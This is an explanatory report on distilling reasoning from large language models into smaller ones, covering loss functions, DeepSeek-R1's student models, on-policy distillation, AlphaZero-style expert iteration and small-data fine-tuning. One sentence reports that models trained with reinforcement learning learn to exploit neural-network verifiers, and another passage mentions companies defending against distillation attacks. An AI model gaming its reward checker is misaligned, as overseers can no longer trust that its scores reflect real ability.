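# Does distillation show that complex reasoning fits in small models, and what follows for self-play and search?

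## What is distillation, and what does it have to do with search?

Distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers usually do it to save money. The teacher is big or slow, and they want a model of nearly the same quality that they can afford to run for millions of users, or on a phone. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google gave the method its present name in 2015 and credited Rich Caruana and collaborators with an earlier version. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes distillation as now a common way to move reasoning ability from larger language models to smaller ones.

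The results have encouraged three separate ideas. The first is that if a small model can learn to solve hard maths problems from a large one, complex reasoning may not require a large model. The second is that training may enable a model to answer quickly what it previously had to work out slowly. The third is that repeating this training may produce models stronger than any teacher available at the start. Distinguishing these ideas requires defining some terms.

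### Networks, reasoning traces and verifiers

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which training changes to improve the outputs. One run of the calculation from input to output is called a forward pass, and it goes through a fixed number of layers. BT4, the chess network that *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) analyzes, has 15 layers and uses all of them whether the position is easy or hard. A language model runs one forward pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. The pass produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program then draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. These probabilities, before any further processing, are the model's policy.

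A language model does a fixed amount of computation per word, which may be too little for a hard problem. It can do more by writing more words before it answers. This working text is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the maths examples used to train its reasoning model R1 averaged 6,094 tokens, so a typical problem takes about six thousand forward passes. The computation a trained model does while answering is called test-time compute.

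Models learn to write useful traces largely through reinforcement learning (RL): the model makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The scorer here is a verifier, meaning whatever decides that an answer is correct. It may be the rules of a game, a proof checker, a set of tests for computer code or another model. For R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each question. In the simplest version of the scoring, a maths attempt earns 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 if not. The training procedure then compares each reward $r_i$ with those of its group:

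$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes every word of the successful attempts more likely and every word of the failed ones less likely. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without anyone showing it how to reason, and its traces grew longer as training went on.

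DeepSeek left proofs out of the maths questions because it was hard to determine whether they were correct. It also did not use a neural network as the verifier for reasoning tasks in R1-Zero's training, because it had found that models learn to exploit such verifiers during large-scale RL.

### Two ways to copy a teacher

The original form of distillation copies the teacher's probabilities. A network's last step turns raw scores $z_i$, one for each possible output, into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, write this step as

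$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1 and a higher value flattens the distribution. Let $p_i$ be the teacher's probabilities and $q_i$ the student's, at the same temperature. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{match}} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. Where the right answers are known, a second term, with a lower weight, rewards the student for those as well.

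Distillation is useful because the student model learns from the probabilities the teacher model assigns to wrong answers. Given a picture of a BMW, a good teacher assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". Ordinary training treats all mistakes alike. In Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*, Vinyals recalls that it penalized confusing a dog with a fox as heavily as confusing a dog with a pizza.

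On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, the large network of Hinton and colleagues made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the usual way and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, since the 146-error network had none of the usual protections against overfitting. Stronger evidence came from another experiment, in which the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single setting in its output layer, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

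The other form of distillation needs only text. Companies that sell access to a model often withhold its probabilities, and different model families cut text into different tokens, so that the probabilities would not line up anyway. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, give these as the reasons why training on text dominates in the distillation of reasoning. The teacher receives questions $x$ with known answers $y$, and for each it writes a trace $\hat r$ and an answer $\hat y$. The researcher keeps the cases where the answer is right,

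$$D = \{(x, \hat r, \hat y) : \hat y = y\}$$

and fine-tunes the student to make those texts likely:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{(x,\hat r,\hat y)\in D} \log P_{\text{student}}(\hat r, \hat y \mid x)$$

The filter checks only the final answer, so a trace that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning stays in. DeepSeek prepared about 800,000 samples for R1, including about 600,000 reasoning traces kept after wrong attempts were discarded. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used such samples to train student models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters.

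The two losses are closely related. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from probability matching on text that the teacher wrote, replaces the sum over the whole vocabulary with the one word the teacher sampled, and drops a term that does not depend on the student. The result is $L_{\text{text}}$ without the filter.

A toy example shows what the replacement loses. Suppose the text so far reads "To solve x² + 5x + 6 = 0, first", and only three words can follow. "Factor" is the natural choice, "complete" (the square) also works, and "differentiate" is useless. An untrained student gives each word a probability of one third. At temperature 1, a training example's push on each word's score equals the target probability minus the student's current probability.

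| Next word | Teacher's probability | Push from the full probabilities | Push from one sampled word, "factor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| factor | 0.70 | +0.37 | +0.67 |
| complete | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.33 |
| differentiate | 0.01 | −0.32 | −0.33 |

Training on the full probabilities barely changes the student's probability for "complete" and sharply lowers its probability for "differentiate". Training on the sampled word lowers both equally, because that word doesn't show which alternatives are sound and which are nonsense. With a thousand samples at this point, about 290 would be "complete", and the average effect would be about the same as training on the full probabilities. But a trace thousands of words long hardly ever reaches the same point twice, so the student gets one sample at each position and has to learn the alternatives from similar passages elsewhere.

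Another weakness of training on the teacher's text is that the student never practises writing its own. Once it makes a mistake the teacher would not make, it is in a situation its training did not cover, and errors can accumulate. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each word, typically by $\log p - \log q$. In the toy case, "differentiate" would score −3.5 and "complete" only −0.14. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares the methods to ways of learning chess. RL is like playing whole games without a coach and hearing only who won; training on a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose positions a novice rarely reaches; on-policy distillation is like having someone grade each of your own moves.

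### Two meanings of "cheaper"

The computation needed to produce an answer is roughly the computation in one forward pass times the number of passes. The computation per pass grows with the number of parameters, and the number of passes grows with the length of the trace. Suppose a model needs 6,000 words of reasoning to solve a problem. A student with a tenth of the parameters that writes the same 6,000 words uses about a tenth of the computation. So does a full-sized model that has learned to answer in 600 words. The small student is evidence about how much storage the skill needs, while the full-sized model is evidence about how many steps it needs.

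Researchers pursue both savings and call both distillation. *Aha-Flow Distillation* (2026) distinguishes work that compresses slow deliberation into fast behaviour from work that aims to get the benefits of long reasoning out of smaller models. *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) chooses a teacher that reasons more efficiently than the student and has it rewrite the student's verbose traces as short ones.

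An older machine translation experiment reduced both model size and search, and could separate the two savings. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) used a teacher network that translated with beam search, a procedure that tracks several partial translations and returns the best complete one. They trained student networks on the teacher's translations. A student with half as many layers, each half as wide, roughly matched the teacher, and after further pruning it had 13 times fewer parameters. The students also did well without beam search, choosing the most likely word at each step. So did a network of the teacher's size trained the same way, which removed the search without reducing the number of parameters.

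### Search as the teacher

Beam search is a simple form of search, which means spending extra computation on one problem by generating several continuations and comparing them. A chess program that looks twenty moves deep is searching, and so is a language model that writes fifty solutions and submits the most common answer. A network with search is usually stronger than the network alone, so the combination can serve as the teacher and the network alone as the student.

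AlphaZero, the program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, built at DeepMind, learns in this way. Its network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move, $\mathbf p$, and an estimate $v$ of how the game will end. The search plays out many continuations from that position. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far and that it has not yet tried often. The share of visits each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol\pi$, generally better than $\mathbf p$. AlphaZero plays both sides of its games with these improved probabilities, which makes it a case of self-play: training on games or tasks that a model generates by playing against itself or setting itself problems. When a game ends, the rules give the result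 $z$, and the network's parameters $\theta$ change so as to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log\mathbf p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The middle term is $L_{\text{match}}$ with the search in the teacher's place, and the last term keeps the parameters small. Training brings the network's first guess closer to the search's result, the next search starts from that better guess, and the cycle repeats. This loop is called expert iteration. The name comes from Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017). *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* applied the method to the board game Hex and compared the network to human intuition and the search to deliberate analysis.

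A network that learns from search can also copy either probabilities or a single output. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the move the search finally chose and another on the share of visits each move had received. The two predicted the search's choice about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%. But the network trained on visit shares played better, by about 50 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, because it had learned which mistakes did little harm.

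When the teacher is a search, the student doesn't have to be small. In AlphaZero, the student is the same network that the search uses. The first teacher in the Hex experiments used random playouts and no neural network, and after further training the student won 87 of 162 games against it. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network of 270 million parameters, about ten times the size of AlphaZero's, on evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish. The network can play without searching because Stockfish did the searching beforehand, which would have taken about 8,864 days without parallel processing.

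### Three claims

The optimistic argument about distillation runs together three claims.

- **Reasoning survives in fewer parameters.** A small student can do most of what a much larger teacher does, given the same room to write.
- **Search can be absorbed into weights.** After training on the results of search or long reasoning, a network reaches in one forward pass, or in far fewer than before, what used to take many. The term for this is internalisation.
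- **Repeating the two compounds.** Each round of search and distillation produces a stronger policy, which supports a stronger search, and the gains continue for many rounds. The essayist Gwern Branwen has made an argument of this kind about OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

A small language model that solves competition problems by writing thousands of words supports the claim that complex reasoning fits in few parameters. It doesn't support the claim about absorption, because the model still writes out all the steps, and it may well manage with so few parameters only because it takes so many steps. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues is the opposite case, a large network that plays without search, though imperfectly.

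Neither kind of result shows that gains compound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that distillation requires an existing teacher and so cannot directly advance the state of the art. Even in on-policy distillation, as Liu and colleagues note, the policy that best satisfies the training objective is the teacher itself. Progress beyond the teacher has to come from the search, and the search has to keep finding improvements on a policy that has already absorbed the earlier ones. Suppose, in round $n$, search adds $g_n$ points of playing strength to a policy of strength $s_n$, and the student retains a fraction $c$ of the gain:

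$$s_{n+1} = s_n + c\,g_n$$

Absorption concerns $c$, while compounding depends on how $g_n$ changes from round to round. If the student keeps 80% of what search adds in each round, absorption is excellent. But if search adds 100 points in the first round and half as much in each round as in the one before, the student's total gain will never exceed 160 points, however many rounds are run.

Success with the loop would not settle the other two claims either. AlphaZero's network stayed the same size throughout training, so its progress doesn't show whether a smaller one would have been enough. In its famous matches, AlphaZero also searched for a minute per move, so those results measure the network and the search together. The rules of chess also gave it a perfect verifier, because they determine the result of every finished game. A loop that trains on its own output without such a check can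 just as easily reinforce its own mistakes.

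## How much of a large model's reasoning survives in a small one?

A student model with a twentieth of its teacher's parameters can score about nine tenths as high as its teacher on competition mathematics. The gap is wider on questions that need specialist knowledge, and much smaller students do considerably worse than the teacher on everything except easy problems. The best-documented evidence comes from six student models that DeepSeek released with R1 in January 2025.

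### The DeepSeek-R1 students

DeepSeek started from six pretrained open models, four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series and two from Meta's Llama 3 series. It fine-tuned them for two or three passes on the roughly 800,000 samples it had prepared for R1 itself. The samples average 5,355 tokens, so one pass covers about 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek did not use the teacher model's probabilities or reinforcement learning to train these models, although it thought that adding reinforcement learning could raise their scores substantially.

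The table gives the main results from *DeepSeek-R1*. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 are sets of mathematics problems, and MATH-500 is much easier. GPQA Diamond has PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. LiveCodeBench and Codeforces test competitive programming. The Codeforces column gives a rating like those used in chess, and the other columns give the percentage of correct answers on a single attempt.

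| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671B) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Llama student, 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
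| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The three largest students score within one problem of each other, so their order means little. The drop from 14B to 7B is real: 14 points on AIME and 15 on LiveCodeBench.

The 7B student scores lower than R1, its teacher, by 4.5 points on MATH-500, 22 on GPQA Diamond, 24 on AIME and 28 on LiveCodeBench. It keeps 95% of R1's score on MATH-500, 70% on AIME and 57% on LiveCodeBench. Its raw score on GPQA Diamond is 69% of R1's, but that includes points available by chance, since each question has four answers and guessing would score 25% on average. Counting only the points above 25%, the student keeps 52%, its lowest share on the four benchmarks. The 32B student keeps 97% on MATH-500, 91% on AIME, 87% on LiveCodeBench and, after the same correction, 80% on GPQA Diamond. The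 benchmarks rank in the same order for the 14B and 1.5B students.

One explanation is that facts take up storage. A student can solve an algebra problem with a modest number of methods and enough written steps, but writing more steps won't give it a property of an enzyme that it never stored. The 70B Llama student fits this explanation. It has twice the parameters of the 32B Qwen student and scores three points higher on GPQA Diamond, but does no better at mathematics or programming. A competing explanation is the training data, which contained 395,285 mathematics samples, 211,129 code samples and only 10,124 science samples. A direct test of factual recall would help decide between the two. R1 itself scored 30.1% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, but DeepSeek published no SimpleQA scores for the students.

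The students also started from different base models, which further complicates the comparison. The 1.5B and 7B students were trained from Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, while the 14B and 32B students were trained from the general version of Qwen2.5. This specialisation probably raised the smaller students' AIME scores. The 8B Llama student, which had no such preparation, scored five points lower than the 7B Qwen student on AIME but two points higher on LiveCodeBench.

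A high retained share on an easy test can also mislead. The 7B student keeps 95% of R1's score on MATH-500 partly because both models can solve most of the problems. The student still gets 7.2% of the test wrong and R1 gets 2.7% wrong, so the student makes 2.7 times as many mistakes. That ratio is higher than on AIME, where it is 2.2, or GPQA Diamond, where it is 1.8.

Some of R1's lead over the students comes from a final round of reinforcement learning that they did not get. The reasoning traces in their training set came from an intermediate version of R1. DeepSeek also used the same 800,000 samples to fine-tune its own 671B base model, in the same way as the students, before that final round. At that stage, the 671B model scored 78.1% on AIME, 71.2% on GPQA Diamond and 64.6% on LiveCodeBench, with a Codeforces rating of 1746. The 32B student is 5.5 points behind this model on AIME, compared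 with 7.2 behind the finished R1. On Codeforces, the gap shrinks from 338 rating points to 55. On GPQA Diamond, however, the student is still nine points behind.

DeepSeek highlighted its 1.5B student, which beat two much larger commercial models on AIME, OpenAI's GPT-4o (9.3%) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (16.0%). But the student lost to both on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. Neither commercial model reasons at length before answering. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests, for example, GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens on average and R1 wrote 8,793. The student's AIME win is therefore as much evidence that long reasoning traces help as of how much reasoning a 1.5B model can hold.

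The AIME scores are unlikely to come from copying known answers. DeepSeek took its mathematics questions for fine-tuning from competitions held before 2023 and removed any text that shared ten consecutive words with a test question. But DeepSeek admits that this filter misses paraphrases, and the filter did not cover the text Alibaba and Meta had used to train the original models.

### What the smaller size saves

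R1 is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only a few of its many blocks for each token, so only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters take part at a time. The students are dense, meaning that they use every parameter for every token. The memory a model needs depends on its total number of parameters, while the computation per token depends on the number in use.

The 32B student needs 21 times less memory than R1 but almost the same computation per token. The 7B student needs 96 times less memory and about 5 times less computation. The 70B Llama student also needs less memory than R1, but it does nearly twice as much computation per token.

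The cost of a correct answer also depends on how much the model writes and how often it succeeds. If $N$ is the number of parameters in use, $L$ the number of tokens per attempt and $a$ the share of attempts that succeed, the computation per correct answer is roughly

$$C = \frac{2NL}{a}$$

The factor of 2 counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. R1's average of 8,793 tokens on the 2024 contest problems is a reasonable value for $L$. On AIME, R1 therefore needs $2 \times 37 \times 10^9 \times 8{,}793 / 0.798$, or about $8.2 \times 10^{14}$, operations for each correct answer. The next table gives every value relative to R1, assuming that the students write equally long traces.

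| Model | Memory | Computation per token | Computation per correct AIME answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama student, 70B | 1/10 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 1/21 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 1/48 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 1/96 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1/447 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

R1 uses 5.3 times as much compute per token as the 7B student, but only 3.7 times as much per correct answer, because the student fails more often. If the student also wrote twice as much as R1, the second ratio would fall below two. The formula leaves out the compute used to attend to earlier text, which grows with the length of the trace. It also assumes that failures can be detected and retried. If the student can never solve a problem, no amount of compute is enough, and such problems can't be seen in the average.

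So the saving is mostly in memory. At one byte per parameter, R1 takes up 671 gigabytes and needs a server with several specialised chips, while the 7B student takes up 7 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. That difference decides the choice for someone who wants to run a model at home. A company that serves millions of requests can share one copy of R1 among many users, so it will care more about the right-hand column, where the 32B student saves almost nothing.

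A small model can also recover accuracy with extra attempts. DeepSeek had each model answer every AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer. This raised the 7B student from 55.5% to 83.3%, above the 79.8% that its teacher, R1, gets on one attempt. The student needs only a hundredth of R1's memory, but its 64 attempts take about 12 times as much computation as one attempt by R1. Even with 64 attempts, the 1.5B student reached only 52.7%, and R1 stayed ahead of both students with 86.7% using the same procedure.

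### Distillation and reinforcement learning on the same network

DeepSeek tested whether a small model could have learned as much without a teacher by running reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, the base model for its 32B student. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of over five million attempts.

The model trained with reinforcement learning solved 47.0% of AIME problems, against 72.6% for the distilled student. It also trailed the student by 7 points on GPQA Diamond and 17 on LiveCodeBench. Both runs started from the same 32-billion-parameter network, so that network can hold a much better policy than reinforcement learning found. Some researchers think the network already had much of the ability and the teacher's text brought it out. Whether or not they are right, the score a small model reaches without a teacher is a poor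 guide to how much reasoning ability it can hold.

The scoring rule helps explain the gap. Each attempt is scored against the others at the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question when all 16 attempts fail. If a small model solves a certain kind of problem once in a hundred tries, all 16 attempts will fail 85% of the time. In distillation, the same model gets a complete solution from the teacher's trace on every example.

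DeepSeek had even less success at smaller sizes. Early runs on a dense 7B model and a 16B mixture of experts brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. Their answers grew longer and became repetitive, but not more accurate. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. That is still far below the 7B student's 55.5%, though the student had the advantage of starting from a newer model.

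The comparison omits the cost of training the teacher. DeepSeek put R1's training at 147,000 GPU hours, or about $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, on top of the much larger cost of the base network. Producing the samples took only 5,000 of those hours, so another student is cheap once a teacher exists. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that further advances may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

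### Grading every word

Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces is the crudest form of distillation, and later work gets more out of small students. One example is on-policy distillation, for which Thinking Machines set out the full procedure in October 2025:

1. The student receives a question and writes an attempt. It need not finish, because the grading doesn't depend on the final answer.
2. The teacher reads the attempt in a single forward pass, which yields the probability $p$ it would have given to each token the student chose.
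3. Each token earns a reward of $\log p - \log q$, where $q$ is the student's own probability for it.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes tokens with high rewards more likely and tokens with low rewards less likely. The updated student then writes new attempts.

Averaged over the student's text, the negative of this reward is a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\log q(x) - \log p(x)\big]$$

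The reverse KL divergence is zero when student and teacher agree. It is called "reverse" because it averages over what the student would write, whereas ordinary distillation averages over what the teacher would write.

The direction of the KL divergence matters when a student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. In the quadratic example again, the teacher gives "factor" a probability of 0.70, "complete" 0.29 and the useless "differentiate" 0.01. Suppose the student can only either choose "factor" every time or choose the three words with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Reverse KL is 0.36 for the first policy and 0.43 for the second, so minimizing it favors the student that always factors. Forward KL is infinite for the first policy, because it gives zero probability to words the teacher sometimes uses, and only 0.19 for the second. Training on the teacher's text minimizes forward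 KL, so it would favor the student that chooses "differentiate" one time in five. Over a trace with many such choices, the student that always takes the reliable option is far more likely to reach the correct answer.

Thinking Machines illustrates the grading with a trick question about how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan. The correct answer is zero, because they melt. A 4-billion-parameter student treated the question purely as arithmetic. The teacher, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, most heavily penalised the words that began each mistake in the reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text.

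In on-policy distillation, the teacher grades only what the student writes, so an approach that the student never tries gets no reward. Thinking Machines therefore began with ordinary fine-tuning. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 400,000 problems with traces written by a 32B reasoning model. This brought the student to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised its score to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 problems.

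By extrapolation, Thinking Machines estimated that fine-tuning alone would have needed about two million problems to reach 70%. The extra computation compares as follows.

| Route from 60% to 70% | Teacher's computation | Student's computation |
|---|---|---|
| More fine-tuning (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

On-policy distillation takes about 9 times less compute than fine-tuning on the teacher's traces if those traces already exist, and about 30 times less if they have to be generated. Both ratios assume that fine-tuning would have kept improving along the same curve, but nobody ran it far enough to confirm this.

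Alibaba's Qwen team, which Thinking Machines cites as its inspiration, reports figures that need no extrapolation. Its fine-tuned 8B student started at 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised that to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. On GPQA Diamond, the student scored 55.6% at the start, 61.3% after reinforcement learning and 63.3% after distillation. Distillation again improved mathematics much more than science questions, by 19 points against 8.

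The Thinking Machines experiment is weaker evidence than it seems that reasoning fits in a smaller model. Its nominal teacher was Qwen3-32B, and the computation figures assume a teacher of that size, but the actual runs used Qwen3-8B because it worked slightly better. This may be an instance of the capacity gap, in which a much stronger teacher helps a small student less than a weaker one does. Because the teacher and student were the same size, the last ten points on AIME show that grading every word is an efficient way to train, but not that reasoning survives a reduction in parameters. The evidence for that comes from the first stage, where an 8B student learned from a 32B model's traces.

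Distillation also requires a teacher that knows something the student doesn't. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which a model is its own teacher. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, averaged 48.5% on four sets of competition problems before this training. Afterwards it averaged between 48.3% and 50.0%, depending on the length of the training attempts, while its answers grew from 9,165 tokens to between 9,805 and 11,151. By the formula above, each correct answer took more tokens in every version.

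### Small models since R1

The 7B student distilled from R1 in January 2025 scored 55.5% on AIME 2024. In May, DeepSeek updated R1 and distilled the new version into Qwen3-8B. According to Thinking Machines, that student scores 86%, which is 6 points more than the original R1. Both the teacher and the starting network had improved. The earlier score evidently reflected the training of the time and not a limit on what a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters can do.

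Before any self-distillation, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 62.5% of AIME 2024, 45.8% of AIME 2025 and 55.0% of AIME 2026. The 2026 score is a check against memorisation, because that contest took place after Alibaba had released the Qwen3 models and so cannot have been in their training data. The model's answers on AIME 2024 averaged 9,412 tokens, so the compute formula needs no assumption about length here. It gives about $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ operations per correct answer, a seventh of the estimate for R1 on the same problems, and the model uses 168 times less memory. These scores show what can fit in 4 billion parameters, whatever mixture of training methods produced it, but not how much of any particular teacher's reasoning survived.

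Commercial products are less informative on that point. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that leading AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. But the companies rarely disclose either model's parameter count, so outsiders can't work out how much smaller the distilled model is.

Recent work has also moved beyond problems with a single short answer. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) trained small models as agents, which carry out long tasks step by step with software tools. It used AppWorld, where a model completes everyday jobs in simulated apps, and SWE-bench Verified, where it fixes real faults in open-source software. The student was Qwen3-4B and the strongest teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Before distillation, the student completed 7% of the AppWorld tasks and 3% of those in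 SWE-bench Verified. Afterwards it completed 48% and 28%. For comparison, R1 had resolved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified in January 2025, with different supporting software and far more parameters. These results show how much the student improved, but GPT-5.6 Luna's own scores would be needed to judge how much of its ability the student acquired.

### How much of the trace does a student need?

GPT-5.6 Luna's full reasoning is hidden, so Kopiczko and colleagues had to train on its visible actions and short summaries of its reasoning. They measured what the summaries add by using an open teacher, Qwen3.6-27B. Training on the teacher's actions alone raised Qwen3-4B's score on AppWorld from 7% to 18%, and training on both actions and summaries raised it to 35%.

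The gain from actions alone is surprising because that training included no reasoning. The researchers left the space for the student's reasoning empty and used a second loss term to keep the model close to its original behaviour. When they let it reason again at test time, it reasoned in its own style and acted more like the teacher. Part of what the student learned was what to do next, and it could combine that with reasoning it already had. Training on actions alone raised the larger Qwen3-32B from 12% to 25%, only slightly more than the smaller student gained. The 4B model trained on actions and summaries did better than the 32B model trained on actions only, so on this task better training text helped more than an eightfold increase in parameters.

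Full traces seem to be better still. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) compares students trained on exact reasoning traces with students trained on high-level summaries, using coding and defensive security tasks. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the students with exact traces did better after fine-tuning and a light round of reinforcement learning, so a little practice did not let the others catch up. OpenAI has a commercial reason to stress the value of traces it keeps hidden, and O'Shei gives no figure for the size of the advantage.

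The direction of the result is expected, given how student models learn. In a full trace, each word follows from the previous ones by a small step, which a small network can learn. A summary omits most of these steps, so the student has to fill the gaps with the reasoning it already has, and smaller students are less likely to succeed.

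## Did the small model learn to reason, or could it already?

DeepSeek's 7B student solved more than half of the AIME 2024 problems after training on R1's traces. But Alibaba had already trained the underlying network on a huge amount of text and specialised it for mathematics, so the student's score alone can't show how much of its reasoning came from the traces.

Such a score has three possible explanations, which make different predictions. Under transfer, the small model learned new methods from the traces. Under elicitation, it already had the methods from pretraining, and the traces trained it to use them by writing at length, checking its work and trying again. Under imitation, it learned the style of the teacher's text but little of the reasoning behind it.

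| | Transfer | Elicitation | Imitation of form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces needed | Many | Few | Few |
| Influence of the student's own pretraining | Moderate | Decisive | Small |
| Problems the student could not solve before, even in hundreds of attempts | It now solves some | It still fails | It still fails |
| Mistakes in the traces | Harmful | Mostly harmless | Harmless |
| Scores on other kinds of problem | Rise where the new methods apply | Rise broadly | Barely rise |

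More than one reading can be true of the same student, since it may have known how to solve some problems and not others.

### Eight hundred traces

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose chat model from Alibaba, on just 800 traces. They started with tens of millions of maths problems, dropped those that a small maths model solved within four attempts, and then kept only those that DeepSeek's 32B student solved in one to three of 32 attempts. That left 2,125 problems. Three reasoning models wrote solutions, which the researchers ranked with a simple formula based on length and on how often they used words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore". They used the top 800 as the training set.

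The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.5% to 63.3%. Training on 400 traces raised it 41 points to 57.5%, and training on 2,000 raised it another 12 points to 69.6%. DeepSeek trained a closely related model of the same size on 800,000 samples, and it solved only about one more AIME problem than the model trained on 2,000.

The gains also spread beyond maths, the only subject of the training problems. On GPQA, a test of biology, physics and chemistry, the score rose from 48.0% to 70.7%. Eight hundred maths solutions can't have taught the model much chemistry, so it must have had the facts already and made better use of them once it reasoned at length.

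Ye and colleagues then trained an older Alibaba model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 800 traces. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as the newer model, but its pretraining data contained weaker mathematics and code. It reached 9.2% on AIME, compared with 63.3% for the newer model. The two models also went through different chat training, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap, but it is hard to attribute a 54-point difference to traces that both models shared. Size also mattered, as a 3B model from the newer series reached only 2.5%.

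Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, got a similar result with 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024, even though the researchers judged that only 53.6% of the traces reached the right answer. Training on their full pool of 59,000 traces took 394 GPU hours instead of 7 and solved one more AIME problem. They also raised the score to 56.7% without further training by making the model reason for longer. Whenever it was about to stop reasoning, their program suppressed the stop marker and added the word "Wait".

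The two teams report different starting scores for the same model on the same 30 problems, 16.5% and 26.7%. The testing set-up can evidently change a score by three problems, or ten points, so a difference of ten points or less between the teams' final scores isn't meaningful. The gains are much larger than that.

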